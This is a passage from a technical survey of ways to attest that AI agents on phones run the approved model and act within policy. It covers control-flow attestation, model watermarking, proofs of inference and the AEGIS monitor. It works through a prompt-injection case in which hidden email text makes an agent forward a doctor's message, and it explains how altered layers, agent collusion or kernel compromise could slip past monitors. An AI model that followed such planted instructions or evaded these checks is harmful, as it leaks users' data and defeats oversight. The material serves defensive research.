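Recording a jump is slow partly because the log must be kept where a compromised program cannot alter it. C-FLAT switches into TrustZone's secure world at every jump. Abera and colleagues cite about 5 microseconds per switch on one Arm processor, and programs can make millions of jumps a second.

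*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents ARA, the most promising recent result for phones. ARA places a protected recorder inside the app's own memory. A recent Arm feature, the Permission Overlay Extension, lets a program change its access to parts of its memory with a single instruction. ARA uses this feature so that the app can reach the recorder's memory only through one fixed entry point. Before the app starts, ARA scans the app's code and removes any instruction that would let the app change these permissions itself.

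ARA would build on phones' existing attestation. On Android, it puts its own public key in the request hash of a Play Integrity request. Google's verdict then links that key to a recognised app on a phone that passed the integrity checks, and the bank can use the key for the secure exchange that sets up later evidence. ARA still relies on Android's kernel, so it protects the recorder from a compromised app but not from a compromised phone.

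No commercial device had the Arm feature when Joia Neto and colleagues ran their tests, so they used a physical Cortex-A76, a processor core found in some phones, and replaced the permission-changing instruction with a harmless write to another register. They logged the jumps of eight programs from SPEC CPU 2026, first with ARA and then with the recorder in a separate process. The Python benchmark took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with the separate process. ARA was 31 to 48 times faster on five of the other programs and 52 times faster on a sixth. The figures for the last program, the SQLite database, are inconsistent. Its running times imply a fivefold difference but its stated overhead implies a 47-fold one, probably because a digit is missing.

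However, Joia Neto and colleagues give no running times for these programs without logging, so although ARA is clearly much faster than a separate process, we can't tell from these results how much it slows a program down.

A second experiment does include an unprotected baseline. ARA decrypted a ten-minute, 2-gigabyte video in roughly 30,000 chunks, and protecting the decryption added 0.13 seconds. Calls into protected memory therefore add little time if a program makes thousands of them rather than millions. An agent that performs a few dozen actions per task could record every one this way with little delay.

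These tests cover much less than a complete Android app. ARA's prototype handles only one thread of execution, while an ordinary app runs many at once. Android also compiles some app code while the app is running, and both ScaRR and ReCFA exclude code created at run time. ARA scans such code for forbidden instructions, but its log of jumps depends on calls that a compiler inserted beforehand. Chilese and colleagues describe one scheme for attesting Android software that follows the app's calls to programming interfaces instead of every jump. It checks the sequence of calls with a neural network, which they consider resource-heavy.

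Other recent work concerns smaller devices. *RunPBA* (2025) uses security features already built into off-the-shelf microcontrollers, so it avoids the custom hardware that many faster designs need. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* deals with a compromised device that stops sending evidence. Auditing designs interrupt the program when the log is full or a timer runs out, and send the log before the program can continue. Something similar would be useful for an agent, because a bank that receives no evidence can't tell an attack from a lost connection.

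### The same path for a different prompt

Even if a future phone had all of this with no overhead, and the bank received a perfect record of every jump in the agent's program, the bank would still have trouble telling the legitimate ticket purchase from the hijacked one.

The language model takes almost the same path through its code whatever the prompt. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a fixed series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. Changing the prompt from "buy a ticket for Friday" to "forward the doctor's message" changes the numbers but hardly changes the instructions that process them.

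The path does vary a little. The model runs once for each token it writes, so longer answers repeat the main loop more times. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and some software switches to a different routine for long inputs. But although the loop count revealed the syringe pump's dose, for a language model it mostly reveals the length of the text, so it can't distinguish a message to a friend from an equally long message to a thief.

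A phone may also do this arithmetic on a graphics chip, which the designs above do not trace. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for programs that run partly on such chips. For a language model, tracing the graphics chip as well would mostly add more records of the same path. If the model runs in a data centre, as it does for Gemini's screen automation, the phone's evidence does not include its path.

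The program around the model is more varied, but it also repeats one short cycle of prompting the model, carrying out its answer and feeding back the result. The honest agent might take eight rounds and the hijacked agent ten, using the extra two to find and forward the doctor's message. But an honest agent might also need ten rounds because the rail app showed an advert and then asked about seat reservations, so the verifier can't treat ten rounds as a sign of attack.

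It also cannot reject the path through the message-sending code. The developer included that code so that users could ask the agent to send messages, so the path belongs in any database of valid paths. Control-flow attestation compares a run with what the program allows, and this program allows the agent to forward a message to anyone.

Abera and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary software, which they place outside C-FLAT's scope. A program reads data from a location in memory and sends it over the network. If an attacker changes that location to the address of a private key, the program leaks the key while following its usual path. The hijacked agent is even harder to catch, because the attacker doesn't corrupt any memory.

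A valid path therefore shows that the agent's program ran as written, but not that the agent did what the user asked.

### Two objections

Some branches do depend on what the agent decides, so the strict version of this argument is too strong. When the program carries out an action, it branches to the code for that action, such as sending a message or making a payment. Only the hijacked run takes the message branch. A verifier with the full log could detect this, and it could raise an alarm if it were told that buying a ticket requires no messages.

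That difference between the runs shows that control flow reveals something about an agent. But the alarm depends on knowing which actions this task permits, and that information has to come from a policy written for the task, because the program's graph does not contain it. The branch also shows only that the agent sent a message. If the user had asked it to send her arrival time to her sister, both runs would take the message branch, and the verifier would need the recipient and the text to tell them apart. If the agent works by tapping the screen, the branch is even less useful, since every tap may run the same function.

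If the choice of action is the only informative branch, there is also little reason to record the others. The file compressor bzip2, one of ReCFA's test programs, produced 206 million control-flow events in a run that normally takes about ten seconds, whereas a list of an agent's actions in a whole task might fill a page. Recording those actions directly, with their recipients and amounts, would give the bank more useful evidence from far less data.

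Data-flow attestation is an alternative because it covers values as well as branches. As future work, Abera and colleagues proposed tracking data pointers and checking what functions receive and return. Chilese and colleagues note that a later design, LiteHAX, tracks data flows to protect against attacks that overwrite data. In the rail app, such a scheme could detect that the payee changed after block 1 had read it, even though the path was normal.

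In the hijacked agent, no value changes outside the program's normal operation. The model writes the unfamiliar number into its answer, the program copies it into the recipient field, and the message goes to that number. If the scheme checks only that the recipient stayed the same between those steps, the run passes.

A stricter scheme could trace the number to its original source, the email. This would not reliably indicate an attack, because the honest agent also takes the user's arrival deadline from an email, and another user might reasonably ask it to text the plumber whose number is in her inbox. Tracking also becomes less precise inside the model, since each word it writes can depend on everything in the prompt. Under strict tracing, both the recipient and the choice of train depend on the user's request and every email the agent has read.

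A verifier could still use a rule such as "send messages only to numbers in the user's request or contacts". Data-flow evidence would help enforce this rule, which would stop the attack in this case. Somebody would again have to decide what the agent may do, because the rule can't be derived from the code or the data flow.

Control-flow attestation remains useful for the small parts of an agent where the order of steps matters. A developer could require every payment to pass through a confirmation screen and every action to pass through a recorder. An attacker who corrupts the program's memory might try to skip either step, like the attacker in the five-block example. Recording the path through those parts could show the bank that neither step was skipped, without logging the millions of jumps in the rest of the program.

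## Attesting which model is running

A bank with a perfect record of the agent program's execution path would still not know which language model chose the actions. Someone could swap the approved model for a copy without its safety training, and the agent program would run as before.

"Attesting the model" can mean three different things:

- The approved weights are loaded on this device. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training.
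- A particular output came from those weights.
- The model has a tested property, such as a good score at resisting planted instructions.

Evidence for one claim often doesn't prove the others. A phone could load the approved weights and then act on text from another model. A correct hash identifies a model but doesn't show that it is any good.

### Hashing the weights and the system prompt

The simplest way to check the loaded weights is to hash them, as with any other software, and compare the result with the developer's published value. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. At an assumed 1 gigabyte a second, hashing it takes about 4 seconds. A user might accept that delay once, when the model loads, but not before every action. An attacker could still alter the weights in memory after the check.

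A hash covers an exact set of bytes. Developers often shrink a model for phones by rounding its weights to 4 or 8 bits (quantization), and each version has its own hash. The verifier therefore needs a reference value for every release in every format.

The model's behaviour also depends on things outside the main file. A LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, can change what a model does without altering the original weights. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, also affects every answer. An attester that does not check both would miss an easy attack.

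In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested such checks in a simulation of organisations whose agents call one another. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, a tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions. Nguyen and Husain tried each attack on five models, with five wordings and three repetitions. Without defences, every model swap succeeded because the replacement model did the job. Edited system prompts failed only 27% of the time, when the model refused to follow them. With the checks on, ATI stopped every attempt of both kinds.

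However, ATI relies on the agent's host to report accurately what it is running. A compromised host could report the approved model while running another, so on a phone a protected component would have to take the measurement.

### Model claims in attestation tokens

The verifier also needs a format for this information. An Entity Attestation Token is a signed set of claims about a device or other entity (O'Donoghue and Wallace, 2024, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*). *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes additional claims for AI agents. The table lists those most relevant to a phone. The last column, which is not part of the proposal, assesses what a phone could establish by itself.

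| Claim | Content | Can the phone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-id | The model's name | No, the owner assigns it |
| ai-model-hash | Hash of the weights and architecture | Yes |
| model-arch-digest | Hash of the model's computational graph | Yes |
| input-policy-digest | Hash of the rules for the model's inputs | Yes, but not whether anything enforces the rules |
| training-data-id | Identifier of the training data | No |
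| dp-epsilon | Strength of a mathematical privacy guarantee used in training | No |
| capabilities, allowed-apis | What the agent is for and which services it may call | No, somebody grants these |

The list has no claim for the system prompt, so someone could edit the prompt without changing any of these claims. Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools only as possible future additions.

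Tokens can be nested. A phone's token might contain a token for the agent, which contains one for each model, and each owner can sign its own part. Messous and colleagues want a trusted parent, such as the TEE, to report the model's hash so that the agent does not attest to itself. If one part fails, the verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy makes an exception.

The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF and is not a standard. The February 2026 version was due to expire on 27 August. An earlier attempt, the IETF draft *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) in Agentic AI*, is no longer active.

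### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly checks a model while it runs on an Arm device, to detect weights that change after loading.

TrustZone typically offers only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, so the TEE can't hold the whole 4-gigabyte model above, which is more than 100 times too large. A device can load the model in pieces, but moving them in and out takes a lot of time. AttestLLM leaves the model in ordinary memory and copies a few of its layers into a protected enclave for each check.

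It recognises a genuine layer by a watermark. A layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list. Before shipping the device, the vendor runs some secret trigger texts through the model and records the activations that enter each layer. The vendor then adjusts the layer's weights slightly, so that multiplying its output by a secret matrix gives a secret string of bits. For layer i, the adjustment minimises

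|W_i · M′_i(A_{i−1}) − B_i| + α‖M′_i − M_i‖²

Here M_i is the original layer, M′_i is the watermarked one, A_{i−1} is the recorded input, W_i is the secret matrix and B_i is the secret string. The first term pushes the output towards the right bits. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and α sets its importance.

Each layer carries an average of 20 watermark bits. Layers with larger peak activations carry fewer because changing them does more damage. The vendor inserts the watermark before quantization and repairs it afterwards, since rounding the weights disturbs it. In a test on a 1-billion-weight model without the repair, one layer in eight failed its check.

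Because the enclave has a recorded input for every layer, it can test layer 17 without running layers 1 to 16. A check works like this:

1. After every f tokens, a timer in the enclave starts a new round.
2. The enclave picks k layers at random, and the device copies them into enclave memory.
3. The enclave decrypts the recorded inputs and secret matrices, runs each layer and extracts its bits.
4. If every bit is right, the model keeps running. After a mismatch, the enclave raises an alert and forces the device to reset. If the check does not arrive in time, the system stops the model.

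### Cost on an Arm processor

Zhang and colleagues ran the checks on an Arm processor with four Cortex-A76 cores and four smaller Cortex-A55 cores. The system had 16 gigabytes of memory and ran Android 13. The enclave was a pKVM protected virtual machine with 512 megabytes of memory. They tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion weights. AttestLLM ran a check every 100 tokens.

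| Average extra cost per token | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM, latency | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| AttestLLM, energy | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Whole model in the TEE, latency | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Whole model in the TEE, energy | 87.8% | 247.2% |

These figures are relative to running the same model without protection. Zhang and colleagues give no figures in milliseconds or joules, so it is hard to judge how much AttestLLM would drain a battery. With a check every 100 tokens, a delay of 8 or 9% means each check takes about as long as generating eight or nine tokens. On a phone that generates 10 tokens a second, that would be just under a second.

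The watermarks changed the models' average accuracy on standard tests by no more than 0.15%. Every layer of the watermarked models passed, and every layer of the unmarked models failed.

### The sampling formula

Since AttestLLM checks only a few layers per round, an altered layer can escape for a while. If a model has M layers and an attacker alters t of them, the chance that a sample of k layers misses every altered one is

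p = C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. After r independent rounds, the chance that all of them have missed is p^r.

Take a model with 32 layers, of which AttestLLM samples 4, the setting for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. With one altered layer,

p = C(31, 4) / C(32, 4) = 31,465 / 35,960 = 28/32 = 0.875

It takes 35 rounds to bring the chance of a miss below 1%. The chance is 1.07% after 34 rounds and 0.93% after 35.

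| Tokens between checks (f) | Tokens until the chance of a miss is below 1% | Time at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,750 | About 3 minutes |
| 100 | 3,500 | About 6 minutes |
| 200 | 7,000 | About 12 minutes |

Zhang and colleagues suggest checking about every 50 tokens where privacy is critical and every 200 to 500 where speed matters more. With 200 tokens between checks, an agent could easily finish buying a train ticket before a check found the altered layer.

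Detection looks better in Zhang and colleagues' own example because the attacker alters more of the model. With 4 of 36 layers altered, ten rounds miss the attack about 0.7% of the time. With one of 32 layers altered, they miss it about 26% of the time. It isn't clear how much harm an attacker could do by altering one layer, because the replacement attacks in the paper changed either four layers or all of them. If all the layers fail their watermark tests, as they did when Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole model, the first round finds the attack.

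### Vendors' property and a trusted operating system

Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to protect device vendors' property. If an adversary, such as a reseller, installs an unauthorised model, AttestLLM stops it from running. It would also stop an owner from running a different model on her own phone.

AttestLLM also acts on the result locally and sends nothing to a bank. For remote attestation, the enclave would have to sign each result together with the bank's nonce, and the vendor would have to vouch for the enclave's software. A protected virtual machine seems a reasonable place to do this.

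The larger difficulty is that AttestLLM depends on Android being trustworthy. An attacker could keep a genuine model in memory for the checks and run another one for the user. To prevent this, AttestLLM uses the hypervisor to monitor the memory pages that hold the running model. But it relies on the operating system for information about those pages, and its threat model assumes the operating system is trusted. A bank that worries about a compromised Android can't make that assumption.

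The experiments also don't show whether the watermark is necessary, because Zhang and colleagues compare AttestLLM only with running the whole model in the TEE. The enclave could instead hash the sampled layers, which would detect any changed byte in them without altering the model. The sampling formula would be the same.

### Proving that an output came from the model

A cryptographic proof of inference establishes the second claim, that particular weights produced a particular output, without requiring the verifier to trust the machine that ran the model. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it hides the weights.

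A small example shows how a verifier can check a large calculation without repeating it. Language models mostly multiply matrices. Suppose the prover multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and computes both sides of

A × (B × r) = C × r

On the left, B × r = (2, 7) and A × (2, 7) = (16, 34). The right side also gives (16, 34), so C passes. If the prover had changed the 12 to 13, the right side would be (16, 36) and the check would fail. The check would miss that false entry only if the second number in r were 0, which is very unlikely when the verifier draws from billions of values. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 48 million multiplications instead of 64 billion.

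Real proof systems use more elaborate random checks. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and the proof then shows that the calculation used those weights. The verifier does not need its own copy of the model.

The calculation must also be exactly repeatable. Ordinary inference rounds its numbers, so the results can vary with the hardware routine and the order of additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to integer arithmetic and proves that version's output. The conversion changes some of the model's predictions. On a standard text, the integer version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company that wanted proofs would have to serve the integer version to its customers.

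The newest systems are far faster than their predecessors. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). VerInf, an older system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's paper.

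*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports how long the DeepProve system takes, without a graphics chip, to generate proofs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Solberg gives the figures for FlashProve's full batch and for zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 server chip | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
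| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 and 24 processor cores | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One A100 server chip | 2,048 | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 32 processor threads | 16 | 104 seconds |

The systems in the table do not all prove the same thing. Sable covers every token of a reply, but its proof is not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg points out that by default each of its proofs checks only one new token, the one that follows a 1,024-token window. The 110 tokens a second are therefore mostly text that the model reads rather than writes. FlashProve also can't handle a context longer than 1,024 tokens.

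No phone could produce these proofs in reasonable time. Sable needs 37 gigabytes of graphics memory and 101 gigabytes of ordinary memory for the run in the table, and FlashProve needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Even with GPT-2 Small, which is much smaller than the models in AttestLLM's tests, proving 16 tokens took nearly two minutes on 32 threads.

A server could generate the proofs, at 6.4 US cents for a 4,096-token proof according to Solberg. If an agent needed ten model calls of that length to buy a ticket, the proofs would cost 64 cents and take a single chip about 15 minutes. Each proof would be about 135 megabytes. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes but take around 17 seconds to check on 24 threads. The bank would probably have to accept the payment first and check the proofs later.

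### Proving only part of the work

Other designs save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a prover that commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check takes 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The client receives about 3.4 megabytes of data. Checking a single path can miss a change elsewhere in the network, so this offers weaker assurance than a full proof. *NanoZK* (2026) breaks the model into pieces, each with a separate proof of under 4 kilobytes. One type of piece takes about 6.3 seconds to prove, even in small models.

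*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is separate from Anthropic's project, samples blocks of the calculation much as AttestLLM does, and lets the server keep its normal arithmetic. If half of the work is false, each random block has a one in two chance of missing it, so the chance that 105 blocks all miss it is 1 in 2^105. Song needs that many blocks because a cheating provider can discard a proof that would expose it and try again. Even with 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of success stays below 1 in 2^40.

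By the same arithmetic, a provider can skip slightly less than half of the work and still pass at the default setting. Song accepts this because common ways to cut costs, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect most or all of the blocks. It would be less acceptable if an attacker needed to change only one reply. Even with sampling, proofs take too much computation for a phone. At a less demanding setting, with a model of only 0.6 billion weights, the prover still took 450 seconds on a server graphics chip.

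### Statistical checks and enclaves

SVIP and TOPLOC check fingerprints of the model's internal values instead of using proofs. As Song summarises them, SVIP trains a second, smaller model to recognise the right internal values. It misses fewer than 5% of substitutions and wrongly flags fewer than 3% of honest runs. TOPLOC records the largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. The fingerprint for 4,096 tokens is about 33 kilobytes, roughly 4,000 times smaller than Sable's proof.

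Fingerprints this small would suit a phone, but Song notes that these methods require the verifier to have both the model's weights and the plain text of the conversation. A bank could download an open model, but it would also need the user's request and the emails the agent read. If the model were secret, the company that owns it would not send the bank its weights.

A third approach is to run inference inside a TEE. The enclave measures its program and the weights, runs the model, and signs hashes of the prompt and output together with those measurements. The bank has to trust the chip's maker, but it doesn't need the weights or a large proof.

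How much a TEE slows a model depends heavily on the hardware. On AttestLLM's Arm processor, running the whole model in the TEE made each token take roughly six to seven times as long. Song cites throughput losses on an H100 server chip of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. If Google's on-device AI seal eventually runs models in protected virtual machines, phones may avoid much of the slowdown caused by TrustZone's small memory. Nobody has yet published measurements for that design.

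### Attesting a tested property

A bank can use a valid model hash to confirm that a model is the approved one, but not to learn why it was approved. Property attestation addresses this by linking the hash to evidence about the model, such as a test score or a record of its training data.

An evaluator could load the model and a set of tests into a server's TEE. The TEE would run the tests and sign the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the score. Later, the phone would attest that it had loaded a model with the same hash. The research designs PAL*M and Attestable Audits use TEEs in broadly this way. The evaluator runs the tests once for all phones with that model, so each phone only has to check the weights.

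The score would be useful to a bank. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, two models never resisted prompt injection without outside help, while another resisted in 93% of trials. A bank might reasonably trust an agent running the more resistant model to make larger payments.

A test score is an average over the test's examples, and an attacker can look for an instruction the test doesn't include. Results for a model alone may not hold once a developer adds a system prompt, an adapter or new tools. The evaluator should also test the quantized version that phones actually run, because its hash differs from that of the original model that was scored.

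The training claims proposed by Messous and colleagues need evidence from even earlier, when the model was trained. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which privacy setting was used in training, so either a TEE has to monitor the training or the bank has to trust the developer's claim.

### When the model runs in the cloud

AttestLLM can't attest a model that runs on a server, as Gemini's does for screen automation. The phone can sign a statement of which screenshot it sent and which instruction it received, and its encrypted connection shows that the instruction came from Google. Neither identifies which of Google's models wrote the instruction.

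The server would have to supply the missing evidence, and the two halves would have to match:

1. The phone hashes the request, including the screenshot, and sends the request with a nonce.
2. A server enclave runs the model. It signs the hash of the weights, the hash of the request, the hash of the reply and the nonce.
3. The phone checks that the hashes match what it sent and received, and records the action it took in response.
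4. The bank receives the server's evidence along with the phone's.

If the server left out the request and reply, it could attest to the approved model while another model answered the phone.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of Apple's AI features, already uses part of this approach. An iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. This lets the phone check the server's software. A bank would need similar evidence that the phone could pass on and that was tied to the particular reply.

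Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on similar protection for model weights and users' data. If a provider offers no enclave evidence, Messous and colleagues propose including the model's name in the token, so that the verifier can check it against a statement from the provider. The bank would then have to trust what the provider says about its own servers.

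### The right model, hijacked

In the ticket example, the same approved model makes both purchases, with the developer's system prompt unchanged. AttestLLM would find every watermark intact. Any certificate the model had for resisting planted instructions would be equally valid in both runs.

A proof of inference would also succeed both times, because it shows that the model produced a given output from a given input. In the hijacked run, the input includes the white text in the email, and from that input the model did produce the instruction to forward the doctor's message.

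Nguyen and Husain's results show the same limit. Their checks stopped every swapped model and every edited system prompt, but only 52% of prompt injections failed with all of ATI's blocking checks on, compared with 51% with no defences. Those injections failed because some of the models refused to follow them.

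## Attesting the agent's actions against a policy

In the honest and hijacked ticket purchases, only the hijacked agent forwarded a message. Signed evidence of the agent's actions could therefore show the bank a difference that software hashes, execution paths and proofs of inference can't. This evidence helps only if somebody has also stated which actions the task allows.

### Policy, observer, record and verdict

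Behavioural attestation is evidence that an agent's observed actions satisfy a stated policy. It has four parts:

- **A policy** defines what the agent may do in this task, in a form that a machine can check. Somebody has to fix it before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.
- **An observer** records the agent's actions. The agent must not be able to alter the observer, switch it off or act by a route that avoids it.
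- **A signed record** lists the actions in order, together with a hash of the policy and a nonce from the verifier. Only the observer can use the signing key.
- **A verdict** is the result of applying the policy to the record. The verifier can compute it from the full record, or a protected component on the phone can compute it and sign the result.

Mathematically, a policy is a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns "compliant" or "violation". It has to take the whole sequence because some rules, such as "pay only once", can't be checked one action at a time.

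Suppose the policy for the train ticket has three rules. The agent may open only the mail app and the rail app (rule 1). It may pay only the rail company, once, and less than 40 pounds (rule 2). It may not send messages (rule 3). The record of the hijacked run might look like this:

| Step | Recorded action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for Friday's appointment | Allowed |
| 2 | Read the email with the hidden line | Allowed |
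| 3 | Open the messaging app | Breaks rule 1 |
| 4 | Forward the doctor's message to an unfamiliar number | Breaks rule 3 |
| 5 | Open the rail app | Allowed |
| 6 | Pay the rail company 34 pounds | Allowed |

The honest run lacks steps 3 and 4, so its verdict is "compliant". Both verdicts depend on the observer having missed nothing and on the three rules capturing what the user wanted.

### Attestation of behaviour before AI agents

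The idea is more than twenty years old. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that a signed hash identifies a program but leaves the remote party to trust the vendor about how it behaves. They proposed running the program in a trusted language runtime, such as Java's, which controls every step of the code it runs. They called this a virtual machine, but it is different from the protected virtual machines Android uses. The remote party sends the runtime a small checking program, and the runtime executes it and reports the result.

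Haldar and colleagues' test case was a file-sharing network similar to Gnutella, where computers could give each other false information about their addresses and files. The remote party's checking program, which they called a protocol watcher, inspected outgoing messages. It checked that a computer gave its own address when announcing itself and that any file it offered existed. An exchange of 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher.

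The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its certificates led back only to the operating system. Even with such hardware, the remote party would still need ordinary signed hashes for everything up to and including the runtime. Behavioural attestation therefore adds to the phone's existing attestation and can't replace it.

Gu, Ding and colleagues (2008) soon took up the idea in *Model-Driven Remote Attestation*, which required a remote system to prove compliance in both its expected and its enforced behaviour. Nauman, Khan and colleagues (2010) presented an early attestation design for Android in *Beyond Kernel-Level Integrity Measurement*. It extended software hashing to cover the code running on top of the operating system as well as the operating system itself, but did not check actions against a policy.

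*A sense of others* (2012) came closer to recording behaviour. It proposed reporting short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, such as opening a file or sending data. With a window of three, the calls "open, read, send, close" yield two sequences, "open, read, send" and "read, send, close". A verifier can compare these with sequences from normal runs, and unfamiliar ones may indicate malware. The proposal treated processing time on the device and network traffic as its two most important measures. *A Complete Behavioral Measurement and Reporting* (Ali, Zuhairi and colleagues, 2017) later optimised behavioural measurement for mobile devices, also aimed at malware.

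Comparing behaviour with normal runs works for a program that does much the same thing every day. An agent does whatever its user asks, so reading an email and then sending a message may be legitimate in one task and an attack in another. Newer designs specify the limits of each task instead of learning what is usual.

### AEGIS

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built AEGIS for agents on computing clusters that many research groups share. It doesn't run on phones, but it addresses the same threat as in the ticket example. Each agent gets a policy profile with limits in five dimensions:

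- **Data access** covers which files the agent may open, which it may only read, and how much data it may handle.
- **Network** covers the servers it may contact and how much it may send.
- **Tools** covers the programs it may start.
- **Execution** covers its running time, its memory and the machines it may use.
- **Data flow** covers the boundaries between projects and any sharing with other agents.

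AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the number of the agent's job, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one. It then works in a loop:

1. Probes inside the Linux kernel watch six system calls. They cover opening a file, reading, writing, connecting to a server, sending data and starting a program.
2. Once a second, a collector on the same machine signs a bundle of evidence. It contains the agent's accesses, its running data totals and a hash of the state of its process.
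3. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also issues random challenges, so that a machine can't delay its reports unnoticed.
4. The verifier returns one of five verdicts: compliant, or a minor, moderate, severe or critical violation.
5. AEGIS responds to the four levels of violation by slowing the job, cutting it off from shared storage, suspending it, or ending it and revoking its credentials.

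The verifier also compares the actions of different agents. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, because two hijacked agents could be using the file to pass data.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a server with 256 processor cores and 1,536 gigabytes of memory. They tried four kinds of attack, three times each. In the first three, instructions were planted in shared data files, in a temporary folder that two users' jobs could both reach, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, two hijacked agents cooperated to smuggle data out.

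AEGIS detected all twelve attacks, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds for each kind of attack. The delay is almost entirely due to the test's design, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting period and the verifier can't act before the period ends. An attack that started just after a report would go unnoticed for about a second.

The agents had already sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, when AEGIS detected the attacks. AEGIS keeps the loss tiny for a cluster with terabytes of research data, but a phone's most valuable secrets may be small enough to leak before detection. A six-digit login code takes six bytes, and the doctor's message might take a few hundred.

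AEGIS raised no alerts in the false-alarm test, which covered 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, including some actions close to the policy's limits. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate actions, and the errors were independent, it would still raise no alerts in about one in 20 tests of this size.

### Which checks caught the attacks

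Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks in a controlled test, removing one part of the verifier at a time: the data limits, the detection of sensitive files, the comparison between agents, and a list of known injection phrases. Each removal let one attack through, so detection fell from 100% to 75%. A policy that restricted only file paths caught none of the attacks.

The 75% figure means three out of four attacks, and the people who built the verifier chose all four, so it can't be used to estimate how often AEGIS would catch an attack in practice. The result does show that no single rule was enough.

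AEGIS leaves the list of injection phrases off by default, so the default configuration would have missed the compromised tool in this test. The list also works by matching known bad patterns, an approach Li and colleagues criticise in other defences because attackers can disguise their wording.

Simpler defences did worse on the same attacks. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file accesses and a strict sandbox (which confines a program to approved resources) each caught two of the four. Analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

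### What AEGIS costs, and who would pay

AEGIS detected all four attacks at every reporting interval tested, from 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Longer intervals delayed detection and reduced the verifier's work:

| Reporting interval | Median detection delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 50.2 milliseconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 500.2 milliseconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5.00 seconds | 0.0039% |

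The figure of about 0.04% at one second covers only the verifier. If a bank ran the verifier, that load would fall on the bank. The phone would still have to run the probes, which added much more overhead in the tests. They made opening a file take 24.0% longer, reading 28.3% longer and connecting to a server 4.04% longer.

Those percentages are a worst case, because each test program only repeated one type of call. A phone agent spends much of its time waiting for a model's answer, so its tasks would probably slow down far less. In a controlled simulation with ten agents, the total overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly compute and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write. Li and colleagues present these figures as trends, not measurements of a deployed system.

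The verifier's own CPU use would matter if the phone checked its actions locally to keep them private. Li and colleagues don't specify whether 0.039% is a share of one core or of the whole server. If it is a share of all 256 cores, it equals about a tenth of one core, which is a larger load for a phone with eight.

AEGIS also depends on the kernel and the collector being uncompromised. An attacker who controls a phone's Android kernel could delete an action before the collector signs the bundle. To prevent this, the observer would need to run somewhere Android can't access.

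### Signed logs and missing actions

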